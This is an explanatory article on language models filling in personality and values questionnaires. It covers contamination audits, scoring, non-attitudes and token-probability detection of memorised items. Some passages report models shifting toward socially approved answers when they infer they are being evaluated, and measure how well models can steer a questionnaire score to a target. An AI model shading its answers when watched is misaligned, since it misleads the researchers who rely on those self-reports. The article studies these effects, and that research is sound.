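# Parroted answers and stable attitudes when language models fill in questionnaires

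## What a questionnaire answer from a language model could mean

Self-report questionnaires are a standard tool of psychology. A person rates how well short statements describe them, and a researcher turns the ratings into scores for personality traits, values or attitudes. In the 2020s researchers began giving the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and treating the answers as evidence of what the models are like.

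Language models learn from text that includes the questionnaires themselves, their scoring rules and a lot of writing about AI systems, a problem researchers call contamination. A parroted answer only reproduces learned text and would stay the same if the model's own behaviour were different. A stable attitude, or disposition, is a tendency that persists across wordings, formats and occasions and shows in what the model does. A single rating on a five-point scale could reflect either.

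### Items, keys and scores

Each statement in a questionnaire is called an item, and the trait, value or attitude that a group of items is meant to measure is called their construct. The *Big Five Inventory* (BFI, often written BFI-44) has 44 items. Each completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who...", and respondents rate it from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The items cover five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a proneness to worry and low moods) and openness to experience.

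Agreeing with a questionnaire item can raise or lower a trait score. For agreeableness, "Has a forgiving nature" is forward-keyed, so agreeing raises the score, while "Starts quarrels with others" is reverse-keyed, so agreeing lowers it. PhenX Toolkit's *Personality Traits* instructs scorers to flip the answers to reverse-keyed items and then average the items for each trait. On a five-point scale, flipping means subtracting the answer from 6.

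Sixteen of the 44 items are reverse-keyed, which gives some protection against response bias, a tendency to pick one end of the scale or one option label whatever the item says. The protection varies by trait. A respondent who marks 5 everywhere scores about 3.2 for agreeableness, where four of nine items are reversed, but 4.2 for openness, where only two of ten are. The openness score looks like a curious and imaginative personality, even though the respondent could have produced it without reading the items.

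Researchers also often give models the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40 in its 40-item version). Its items are short portraits of imaginary people, and respondents rate how similar they are to each person on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". For instance, a portrait of someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things measures how much the respondent values power. The questionnaire follows the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which distinguishes ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2012) explains that in this theory the values form a circle, with similar motives side by side. A person who prizes tradition will probably also prize conformity,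 and is less likely to rank novelty and excitement highest.

Psychologists judge a questionnaire partly by its internal consistency, the degree to which answers to items on the same construct agree. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. A high alpha shows that answers to the items are related, but not why. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports alphas of at least .930 for a questionnaire made for language models. The models' scores, however, had an average correlation of only .09 with human ratings of their behaviour.

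### How a model fills in a questionnaire

A language model continues the text it is given, which is called the prompt. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example dialogues and on feedback about its replies. To give either kind of model a questionnaire, a researcher writes a prompt that contains the instructions, the scale and one or more items, and records the text the model produces.

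Prompts vary a good deal. In a BFI-44 prompt from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), the model plays a participant in a personality study, must give all its answers in one block of machine-readable data, and must not mention being an AI. In the PVQ-40 prompt from *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), the model must answer with one of the six standard phrases. This prompt has two versions, which list the phrases in opposite orders.

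A researcher must also decide whether to present each item alone in a fresh context or in a shared context, where the earlier items and the model's answers stay in the prompt. Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, tried both with OpenAI's GPT-3 and a 21-item version of the values questionnaire. With each item alone, GPT-3 rated almost everything as important. On a scale with a maximum of 6, security averaged 5.87, power 5.34 and conformity 4.51. When the earlier answers stayed in the prompt, those averages fell to 2.69, 2.92 and 2.17, while benevolence fell only from 5.95 to 5.30.

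Miotto and colleagues considered the second profile more coherent and human-like, which was partly true. But because a language model continues text, it also tends to continue patterns in its own earlier answers, and some of the correlations look more like a result of that than of a set of values. The correlation between universalism and stimulation was −.03 with separate items and −.94 with shared context, compared with .28 in the human reference data.

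Even the order of the items can affect a model's answers. *CAPE* (2025) compared random order, grouping by trait and a fixed rotation through the five traits. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo barely changed, but those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted markedly, especially when items were grouped by trait.

A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. Researchers therefore ask each question many times. Miotto and colleagues collected 100 responses per item for most of the temperatures they tested.

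### Five explanations for one answer

If a model answers 5 to "Has a forgiving nature", the statement may have appeared in its training data with the answer people usually give, and the model may be repeating that answer.

Even with no memory of the sentence, a model may also be able to tell from the wording that the questionnaire is measuring agreeableness, an ability called construct recognition. The model can then give whichever answer makes a respondent look good, a tendency psychologists call social desirability. There is evidence that models do something similar. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers to Big Five surveys moved towards the socially approved end of each trait once the models could infer that someone was evaluating them.

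The 5 may instead come from a learned description of AI assistants. Plenty of text describes them as patient and hard to offend, and a model can apply that description to itself without any information about its own conduct. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' self-reports barely predicted their own behaviour, and that generic reports predicted it better.

The model may simply favour high numbers. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) tested for this kind of bias with the Beck Depression Inventory, in which each of 21 questions has four answers numbered 0 to 3. The researchers reversed the order and numbering of the answers, then converted the results back to the original scale. A respondent who attends only to content would get the same score both times. Scores fell significantly for GPT-4o mini and a Llama model, as they would if the models favoured higher-numbered or later options, and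 rose slightly for a Qwen model.

And the model may simply tend to forgive, and answer 5 because it does.

These explanations part ways when a researcher changes the item:

| Source of the "5" | New wording, same meaning | Reversed item ("Holds grudges") | Scenario about an offence | Same item again, fresh context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled item and usual answer | May change, as the text no longer matches | No clear expectation | No link expected | Same |
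| Recognised construct, approved answer | Same while the purpose is plain | Disagrees | Forgiving if the test is obvious, perhaps not if it is hidden | Same |
| Learned description of AI assistants | Same | Disagrees | Claims to forgive; conduct may differ | Same; other models answer alike |
| Preference for high numbers | Still 5 | Still 5, a contradiction | Depends on how the options are laid out | Same until the numbering is reversed |
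| Tendency to forgive | Same | Disagrees | Forgives | Same |

Asking again is the weakest of these checks, because under all five explanations the model would be expected to repeat its answer. It can show that an answer is mostly noise, but little else. Rewording the item helps detect simple recall, and reversing it helps detect a preference for high numbers. Neither can distinguish a tendency to forgive from an approved answer or a stock description of AI, because a model that understands the item will answer both versions consistently in all three cases.

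Scenarios are more informative, but a transparent one (a colleague apologises sincerely; do you accept?) is just a longer version of the original item. A model's account of what it would do in a scenario is also still a self-report, which is a different measurement from observing what it does when a user insults it and then asks for help. A real tendency could be narrower than the item. If a model forgives rudeness but not deception, for example, mixed results would be correct.

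More than one of these explanations can apply to the same answer. For example, a model could have a mild tendency to forgive and also a mild preference for high numbers that pushes its answer from 4 to 5.

### Why a source in the training text does not settle the matter

Searching the training data may not be enough to tell whether a model's answer is parroted or expresses an attitude of its own. The answer could closely follow a passage the model learned from and still express its own attitude, or match no passage and still not express one.

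Tracing an answer to the training text doesn't show whether it is parroted, because every tendency of a model comes from training. A developer might post-train a model on a document that describes the assistant as forgiving, and on thousands of dialogues in which the assistant responds calmly to abuse. If the model then describes itself as forgiving on a questionnaire and stays calm under abuse, both the answer and the calm have an obvious source in the text. If the developer uses only the document, the model may well give the same answer without the matching behaviour. The answer has the same source in both cases. Knowing that source helps to explain the answer, but the behaviour has to be tested separately.

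A better test is whether the answer stays the same when the wording, format and occasion change, and whether it depends on the model's own behaviour. For example, a model that rates itself as forgiving should have given a lower number if it were less forgiving. An accurate answer can fail this second condition and still be parroted, as when a forgiving model calls itself forgiving only because text about AI assistants describes them that way.

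Dependence is harder to check than persistence, since nobody can observe how the same model would have answered if it behaved differently. Researchers can approximate this by altering a model's behaviour and asking again, or by comparing models that behave differently. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) compared models' answers about grammar and word prediction with the probabilities that the models assign to text, both within a model and across models. If a model had special access to its own workings, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than those of a similar model. No such advantage remained once the analysis accounted for the similarity between models.

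That experiment was about linguistic knowledge, and its result might not carry over to temperament. But *Don't Ask* (2026) reports a comparable result for feelings. When models rated affective states on a numeric scale, the ratings were not specific to any one state and depended little on who the question was about.

The prompt can also supply the answer. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered the internal activity of three open models and asked them about states resembling feelings. Mismatched example answers in the prompt shifted the models' reports towards the kind of answer in the examples. Konrad concludes that a self-report is evidence about behaviour in a particular prompt environment, but is not by itself evidence that the model represents itself.

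### Non-attitudes in opinion polls

Pollsters faced a version of this problem long before language models. In a 1964 essay, the political scientist Philip Converse examined a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the results and the debate that followed. Correlations between a person's answers two years apart were only about .3 to .5. Correlations over four years were typically just as high, though they would be expected to be lower if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion on these issues and picked answers more or less at random, out of courtesy or to avoid looking ignorant. He called such answers "non-attitudes".

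Others blamed the questions, including Christopher Achen, who reanalysed the same data and attributed the instability mainly to poor measurement of reasonably stable opinions. When a model's answers vary, the model may likewise have no attitude on the subject, or the item may measure its attitude poorly.

George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati removed the ambiguity by asking people whether to repeal the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", a law the researchers had made up. A third of respondents took a firm position, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019). In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) later found that a significant minority of the British public also gave opinions on policy issues that did not exist.

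People invent opinions partly because of how they are interviewed. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, gave different versions of the questions to different groups and traced the invented opinions largely to the pressure to answer, which depends on how interviewers treat "don't know". In a 1978 American survey that Smith cites, 4.7 percent of people said "don't know" when asked to place themselves between liberal and conservative, and 22.4 percent did so when the question offered it as an option. Prompts for language models seldom offer it. Many allow only a number or a fixed phrase, so a model will produce data even if it has nothing to report.

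Not all of the invented opinions were random. Smith describes respondents who guessed at a meaning and answered from a general outlook. Asked about the Monetary Control Act, a real but obscure bill on bank regulation, many people took it for a measure against inflation and supported it for that reason. Such answers can correlate with a person's other views, and Smith expects them to show some consistency over time, even though the person has never had an opinion on the bill. Similarly, a model that works out what an item measures and answers accordingly could give correlated and somewhat consistent answers without ever having had an opinion on the item.

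The tests for non-attitudes in people only partly carry over to language models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which raises the possibility of non-attitudes among the people who rate AI replies for post-training, lists the usual signs: the answers do not predict behaviour, do not correlate with related attitudes and do not stay the same over time. Parroted answers from a model can easily pass the last two checks, because a memorised reply is about as stable as a reply can be, and a model that has learned which items belong together can answer them consistently. The evidence must therefore come mostly from whether the answers predict the model's behaviour.

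### Early warnings about questionnaires for models

In a 2022 study that they presented as the first psychological assessment of GPT-3, Miotto and colleagues gave the model a 60-item personality inventory and the values questionnaire. They found scores close to those of human samples, but warned that GPT-3 had plausibly seen both questionnaires in training and might even have learned from the research literature which personality profile researchers expect to find. They argued that a fair test would use items the model could not have seen, either from unpublished questionnaires or newly written. They also noted that nobody has validated such items, so a surprising score could reflect a bad questionnaire as easily as an unusual model.

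Many researchers used the published questionnaires anyway. By September 2024 the practice was common enough that Pikuliak objected to the trend in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models* (2024). Pikuliak argued that people had become better at building language models than at analysing them. Existing benchmarks were often too narrow, generalised poorly and could leak into training data, so polls and questionnaires written for humans seemed like a useful alternative. Pikuliak reviewed several papers that used them, found weaknesses in their methods, and argued that the approach easily leads to false results. Pikuliak thought such results could do harm because debates about AI safety and regulation were drawing on claims about what models are like.

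Neither warning included a measurement of how much the models had learned about the questionnaires. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) measured this for 21 models in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* and found strong contamination for both the BFI-44 and the PVQ-40.

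## An audit of what 21 models know about four questionnaires

Han and colleagues used five tasks to test separately whether models can recite a questionnaire's items, whether they know how psychologists score them, and whether they can answer so as to produce a particular score. The 21 models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the makers of the Chinese models Qwen and GLM.

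Besides the BFI-44 and the PVQ-40, the audit covered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3). The MFQ measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The SD-3 measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each experiment ran three times.

### The five tasks

Item 21 of the BFI-44, "Tends to be quiet", measures extraversion. PhenX Toolkit lists it as reverse-keyed, so disagreeing raises the score.

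In the first task, reconstruction, the model is given only the questionnaire's name and the number 21, and must reproduce the item's exact wording. The closer the answer's meaning is to the real item's, the higher its similarity score.

In the second task the model sees the item with its most informative word hidden, presumably "quiet" in this case, and must supply the word. A psychology expert chose the words to hide. The measure is the success rate:

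success rate = (1/N) × Σ I(kₙ = k̂ₙ)

Here N is the number of items, kₙ is the hidden word in item n, k̂ₙ is the model's guess, and I is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. A synonym counts as a failure.

In the third task, the model sees the whole item and a list of the constructs that the questionnaire measures, and has to choose the one the item belongs to. The task is scored with F1, which combines precision and recall. For extraversion, for example, precision is the share of the items the model assigned to extraversion that belong there, and recall is the share of the extraversion items that it found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), calculated for each construct and then averaged, and a perfect score is 1.

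The fourth task is about scoring. The model sees the item, the construct and the response options, and must state how many points each option is worth. If the options for "Tends to be quiet" run from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the right answer is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's numbers and the official ones:

option-score error = 1/(N × R) × Σᵢ Σᵣ |sᵢ(oᵣ) − ŝᵢ(oᵣ)|

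R is the number of options, sᵢ(oᵣ) is the official score of option r on item i, and ŝᵢ(oᵣ) is the score the model gives it.

In the last task the model receives a target score and must pick the option that produces it. For a target of 5 on "Tends to be quiet", it should disagree strongly. The error is the average distance between the target tᵢ and the score t̂ᵢ that the model's choice earns:

target-score error = (1/N) × Σᵢ |tᵢ − t̂ᵢ|

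Han and colleagues ran this task with the lowest, middle and highest score as targets and averaged the results.

### What guessing would achieve

An error of 0.44 points has to be compared with the error expected from guessing. Suppose a model picks scores at random on a five-point scale. If the right score is 1, the possible errors are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2. If it is 2, they average 1.4, and if it is 3, they average 1.2. By symmetry, the averages for 4 and 5 are 1.4 and 2. The guessing baseline for option scores is the mean of these five averages, 1.60.

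The target task uses only 1, 3 and 5, so its baseline is (2 + 1.2 + 2)/3, or 1.73. On a six-point scale like the PVQ-40's, the same calculation gives about 1.94 for option scores and 2.17 for targets.

These baselines are easy to beat. Giving every option a score of 3 produces an average error of only 1.20. A model could also number the options 1 to 5 from disagreement to agreement and ignore reverse-keying. On the 28 forward-keyed items of the BFI-44, this produces no errors. On the 16 reverse-keyed items, the errors are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, which average 2.4. The average error over the whole questionnaire is therefore 16/44 × 2.4, or 0.87. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an error of exactly 0.87 on this questionnaire, with no variation between runs, so it may well have used this strategy. Its result is far better than chance, but a model could get it without any knowledge of the scoring key.

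### The results

Higher numbers on the first three measures, and lower numbers on the two errors, suggest more familiarity with the questionnaire. The figures in brackets are the scores for a general definition of the construct when it replaces the model's reconstruction.

| | Reconstruction (definition) | Hidden word | Construct (F1) | Option-score error | Target-score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
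| BFI-44 | 0.36 (0.32) | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| PVQ-40 | 0.37 (0.41) | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| MFQ | 0.17 (0.30) | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| SD-3 | 0.24 (0.19) | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Average of all models | 0.31 (0.32) | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Han and colleagues conclude that contamination is widespread, and stronger for the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 than for the MFQ and SD-3. They suggest that the first two are more common online and in research, and point to the citation counts of the main papers: about 12,600 for the BFI, 7,100 for the PVQ, 4,200 for the MFQ and 3,400 for the SD-3.

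The table supports this ranking only in part. The MFQ stands out, with the weakest reconstruction and the largest errors. But the SD-3, the least cited of the four, has a slightly lower option-score error than the BFI-44, and the models filled in about as many hidden words on the MFQ as on the BFI-44. The PVQ-40's lead on hidden words could come from its wording rather than from memory. Its portraits usually make the same point in two sentences, so a reader can often work out a missing word from the rest. None of the portraits is reverse-keyed, which also makes the option scores easier to get right.

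Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family. On the BFI-44, GPT-5 nano supplied 25% of the hidden words, GPT-5 mini 57% and GPT-5 84%. But Qwen3-235B supplied fewer of these words than the much smaller Qwen3-14B (14% against 21%), and Llama 3.1 405B had an average option-score error of 2.29, well above the guessing baseline for a five-point scale.

The Llama model's option-score error on the BFI-44 was 2.25, which is worse than guessing and so needs a systematic cause. A model that reversed the direction of every item would have an error of 2.40. But the Llama model's target-score error on the same questionnaire was only 0.53, which would be very unlikely if it had the directions backwards. It probably wrote the scores in the wrong order or misunderstood the format. Similarly, Qwen3-235B hit every target on the BFI-44 but had an option-score error of 0.86. A large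 error on the option-score task is therefore weak evidence that a model does not know the scoring.

### Recall of the items

Reconstruction is the most direct test of memory, since the prompt contains nothing of the item. It is also where the average result is least impressive. Han and colleagues compared the models' answers with a text that nobody would mistake for a questionnaire item, the definition of the construct. For extraversion this is a list of qualities such as sociable, forceful, energetic and adventurous. The definitions scored 0.32, against 0.31 for the models. (The plain mean of the four questionnaires' figures in the table gives 0.285 for the models and 0.305 for the definitions, so the comparison doesn't depend on how one averages.)

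A typical model's reconstruction was therefore no closer to the real item than a general description of the trait was. A model can do that well by knowing roughly what the questionnaire is about and making up a suitable statement. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found direct evidence of this in *Plausible but Not Valid*, where they asked 37 models to recall items from Lithuanian versions of workplace questionnaires. Several Gemini and open-weight models produced sentences that sounded like items on the right construct but were not in the questionnaire.

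GPT-5, however, had a reconstruction score of 0.67 on the BFI-44, about twice that of the definition. Han and colleagues also had another model grade how similar each reconstruction was to the original, from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar). GPT-5 averaged 5.74, while most of the other models averaged 2 or less. It is hard to see how GPT-5 could have done this without having learned the items and their order. It recalled the MFQ less well, scoring 0.31 compared with 0.30 for the definitions.

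The average could also understate what models have learned, because some declined to answer. On the BFI-44, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.5% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B 97.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 71.2%. Han and colleagues attribute refusals to concerns about copyright, but their filter also counts replies such as "I don't have enough information", which may be true. They removed all these replies before scoring, leaving few answers from some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 on the MFQ but refused 96.9% of the requests. With 32 items and three runs, that score is based on about three answers.

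An earlier version of the audit, which Han and colleagues revised in January 2026, shows how much refusals can affect the scores. It measured reconstruction by the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the real item, divided by the average length of an item. The average was 1.92, worse than the score of about 1 that a blank answer would have received. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the worst score, 8.51, largely because its polite refusals were much longer than items such as "Tends to be quiet".

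Even a model that doesn't refuse may fail to recite text that was in its training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reviews 50 papers on detecting contamination and the assumptions behind their methods. A text usually has to appear repeatedly in training before a model can reproduce it word for word. Asking for items by the name of a dataset can also miss real exposure if the model didn't learn to link the name to the content. For example, a model might have learned the item "Tends to be quiet" without learning that it is number 21. Searching the training data would be better, but it was undisclosed for all ten leading models that Fu and colleagues checked. Other researchers measure the probabilities a model assigns to the words of an item, which doesn't require recitation.

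The hidden-word task avoids the problem of numbering, but it mixes memory with guessing from context. Context helps more with some items than with others. Many adjectives would fit "Tends to be ___", so a model that produces "quiet" has probably seen the item. The same blank could also come from item 18, "Tends to be disorganized". If the expert hid the adjective in both items, the prompts were identical, and a model that always gave the same answer would get one wrong even if it had memorised the whole questionnaire. Because items like these are hard to guess, GPT-5's 84% on the BFI-44 is strong evidence of memory. The overall average of 39% is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many words a model would get right if it had never seen the questionnaires. The task assumes that a model which has seen a text can fill in its key information, and Fu and colleagues list this among the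 assumptions that nobody had properly verified.

### Knowing the scoring or working it out

Han and colleagues call the third and fourth tasks "evaluation memorization". In these tasks, the models named the right construct with an average F1 of 0.94, and nine of the 21 made no errors on the option scores of the BFI-44. Six models account for more than nine-tenths of the total error on that questionnaire, so the average error of 0.41 is higher than the typical model's error.

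But neither task requires memory. In the construct-naming task, the prompt includes the item and the list of possible answers. Someone who had never heard of the Big Five could match "Tends to be quiet" with extraversion, or "Worries a lot" with neuroticism. In the option-score task, the prompt includes the name of the construct and an instruction to reverse the scores where necessary, so the model only has to decide, for example, whether quiet people are more or less extraverted.

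Memory and comprehension would produce the same result on familiar items, so separating them requires repeating the tasks with new ones. A researcher could write new statements about the same five traits, decide which are reverse-keyed, and check that no close copies exist online. If models named the construct equally well for old and new items, memory would not be needed to explain their success on the old ones. If they did clearly worse on the new items, and human readers found both sets equally easy, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of what memory adds. Fu and colleagues describe the same approach for ordinary benchmarks, comparing a model's performance on a test it may have seen with its performance on a similar unseen test. They add that the method is hard to evaluate because it depends on having a suitable unseen test.

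Han and colleagues did not include such a control. Some evidence suggests that comprehension explains much of the result, since in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* models could still often name the construct after researchers had reworded the items to make it less obvious.

A model can give the approved answer whether its knowledge comes from memory or comprehension, but the source affects how researchers can fix the problem. If models rely on memory, replacing the published items with new ones should help a lot. If they rely on comprehension, a new item that plainly asks about forgiveness will have the same weakness as the old one, and researchers will need items whose purpose is harder to see.

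### Steering a score

Han and colleagues expected that models which had memorised both the items and the scoring procedure could choose answers that produce a desired score. The models did this fairly well, with an average error of 0.45, against 1.73 for guessing. GPT-5's error was 0.10, almost all of it from the MFQ.

The results for individual models suggest that the ability to hit a target score doesn't depend much on remembering the items. On the BFI-44, GPT-5 nano supplied only a quarter of the hidden words but hit almost every target, and Qwen3-14B supplied 21% and had a target-score error of 0.03. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied 73% but had an error of 0.28. Knowing how the questionnaire is scored wasn't enough to hit the targets either. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no errors in its option scores but had target-score errors of 0.38 and 0.46.

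A model can find the right option by reasoning from the instruction. If the instruction asks for a high extraversion score and the item describes being quiet, the model can infer that quiet people are less extraverted and choose "disagree". It could do the same for an item it had never seen. Newly written items would separate memory from comprehension in the scoring tasks, and they would be useful here too.

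Being able to steer a score is also very different from doing so unprompted. The prompt in this task names the construct, gives the target and tells the model to choose the option that produces it. An ordinary questionnaire prompt does none of this, so a model that deliberately or habitually shaped its profile would have to recognise what each item measured, have a target of its own, and answer accordingly without being asked. The audit shows that many models could manage the last step if they had a target, but it provides no evidence that they have one. The shift towards socially approved answers that Salecha and colleagues found comes closer to such evidence, because nobody tells the model which score to aim for.

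### Whether familiarity changes ordinary answers

The models do not describe themselves in any of the five tasks. Han and colleagues did not compare the models' ordinary questionnaire scores with their familiarity scores, and they leave the effect of contamination on evaluation results to future work. So the audit cannot show whether GPT-5, which has nearly memorized the BFI-44, would have a different personality profile if it had never seen the questionnaire.

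It isn't obvious that memorizing a questionnaire would change how a model answers it. When a mathematics benchmark leaks into the training data, the right answers often leak too, and a model that has memorized them scores higher. But a personality questionnaire has no right answers. The text of "Tends to be quiet" and the rule that it is reverse-keyed don't indicate whether to agree. A model would need other information for that, such as records of how people usually respond, research papers describing a typical profile, or text about what AI assistants are like. The audit doesn't test for any of these, though they are the most likely sources of a parroted answer.

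Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė come somewhat closer, because they compare recall with actual questionnaire answers. They gave the 37 models profiles of real Lithuanian employees, had them answer as those people would, and measured how closely the answers resembled the human data. They tested recall by asking for an item by its number and by showing one item and asking for the next. Even the best model came close to the exact wording for only 4.7% of items, and 22 models never did. Across models, the correlation between recall and human-like answers was −0.04.

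This rules out word-for-word memory of the Lithuanian items as the reason that some models gave more human-like answers. It is weaker evidence about contamination in general, because more than half the models scored zero on recall and the rest scored a few per cent. Recall hardly varied, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. Models may also have learned the questionnaires in English. GLM-5.1 could not reproduce the Lithuanian wording but began listing items in English that matched the original. Finally, the models were answering as other people, so the result may not apply when a model answers for itself.

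## Detecting familiar test items from token probabilities

Even a model that knows a questionnaire well will do badly on the recall tasks that Han and colleagues used if it refuses to recite the text or has learned an item without its number. Measuring token probabilities avoids both problems, because the researcher supplies the item and checks how well the model predicts it.

In *LogProber*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) developed a method of this kind for short test questions. It uses only the probabilities of the question's tokens, because a model can give an answer with high confidence either from having memorised it with the question or from working it out. Many models are nearly certain how to continue the string 178178178, for example, though that exact question is very unlikely to be in their training data. The wording of a question is much harder to work out, so a model that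 predicts it closely was probably trained on it.

### From probabilities to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The method takes the probability of the token that does come next, converts it to a logarithm, and adds up the logarithms along the question:

L(x) = Σₜ₌₁ˣ ln p(token t | the tokens before it)

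A token to which the model gave a high probability barely changes the total, while an improbable one lowers it a lot. The curve therefore starts close to zero and can only fall or stay level.

Suppose a question has 20 tokens. If it is new to the model, each token might have a probability of about 0.25, and the curve of cumulative log probability would fall steadily to −27.7. If the model has memorised the question, the first five tokens might still have probabilities of only 0.1 each, because they could begin many different texts. The model could then predict the rest from memory, with probabilities around 0.99. The curve would fall to −11.5 over the first five tokens and then stay almost flat, ending at −11.7.

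In the first version of the paper, from August 2024, Yax and colleagues summarised each curve by fitting a function to it:

f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

The function starts at 0 and levels off at −A, so A is the total amount of surprise. B sets how quickly the curve approaches −A, with 63% of the drop complete at x = 1/B. A memorised question should have a low A, because little of it is surprising, and a high B, because the surprises come early. Neither value is enough on its own to identify a memorised question. A short sentence of common words can have a low A even if it wasn't in the model's training data, and a strongly patterned text such as 178178178 also levels off once the pattern is clear, although more slowly than memorised text.

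The fit is less informative for unfamiliar text. If a curve is nearly straight, many pairs of A and B with the same product fit it about equally well, so the separate values mean little. In a later version of the paper, Yax and colleagues replaced the fit with a single number, the Safe Score. To compute it, they put the best-predicted tokens first, adjust for the question's length, and take the logarithm of the area between the resulting curve and zero. They treat any question that scores below 1 as probably contaminated.

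### Seven old problems and seven new ones

Yax and colleagues tried the method on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which a model had almost certainly seen. The test is a short set of problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but the tempting answer is 10p. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* notes that this problem has appeared in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and in The New York Times, so it is familiar to many human participants too.

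Each of the seven old problems has a new counterpart with the same structure. Yax and Palminteri had helped write the new problems for another study. In the counterpart to the bat and the ball, a scarf and a hat cost €220 together, and the scarf costs €210 more than the hat. The correct price of the hat is €5, and the tempting answer is €10. The model was Meta's LLaMA 7B, which finished training well before the new problems appeared.

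| Average | Old problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| log A | −1.04 | 1.28 |
| log B | 3.38 | 0.37 |
| Safe Score (later version) | −0.40 | 2.64 |

If the logarithms are natural ones, A was about ten times smaller for the old problems and B about twenty times larger.

The difference is large, but wording could account for some of it. Some of the new problems are worded less naturally, such as one in which a marathon runner arrives "both at the 100th highest and the 100th lowest position". Odd phrasing is harder to predict even when neither version was in the training data. Ruling this out requires comparing different models on the same questions.

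### Teaching a model the question, the answer or both

Yax and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. They used Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions with replies, and mixed in the seven new problems so that each one appeared 30 times during training. They trained separate copies to predict both the question and the answer, only the question, or only the answer given the question. They also trained a control copy on Alpaca alone.

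| What the copy learned to predict | Do the new questions look familiar? | Accuracy on the new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (control) | No | Average |
| Question and answer | Yes | High |
| Question only | Yes | No improvement |
| Answer only | No | High |

The average Safe Score was −0.83 with training on both and 2.98 for the control. The questions were identical, so their wording cannot explain the difference.

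Training on the questions alone made them look familiar but didn't help the model solve them. This is probably the closest match to training on research papers that include a personality questionnaire, since they often print the items without anyone's ratings. Token probabilities might then show that an item was in a model's training data, but that exposure need not affect the model's rating.

With answer-only training, by contrast, the model learned the answers but the Safe Score did not detect this. A model can repeat a memorised answer when the question appears in the prompt without being able to write the question itself.

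### Learned replies to unfamiliar questions

Developers often train assistants in just this way. According to Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, the most common objective for training on example dialogues ignores errors in predicting the prompt:

loss = −Σᵢ Σⱼ ln P(rᵢⱼ | Pᵢ, rᵢ₁, …, rᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) / Σᵢ |Rᵢ|

Here Pᵢ is a prompt, rᵢⱼ is the j-th token of the reply to it, and |Rᵢ| is the length of that reply. Training lowers the loss by making the replies more probable. The prompt is only context, so learning to predict it does not lower the loss. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, also describes leaving the prompt out of the loss as the default for data made up of prompts and completions, but for whole conversations the developer has to switch this setting on.

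Suppose the training data contain many dialogues in which a user asks whether the assistant holds grudges and the assistant replies that it doesn't. The model would learn that answer, but the item "Holds grudges" could still look unfamiliar from its token probabilities. A researcher who relied on those probabilities might then mistake a parroted answer for an attitude. A high Safe Score is evidence that the model has not memorised the item, but not that it has worked out its own answer. Finding learned replies requires other methods, such as searching the instruction data.

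The grudge example goes beyond what Yax and colleagues tested. They trained their model on the exact questions they later asked, and they leave training on similar questions to future work. Training on similar questions seems more likely for self-reports, since few developers would have a reason to put questionnaire items into training dialogues, but many would want the assistant to describe itself in a particular way.

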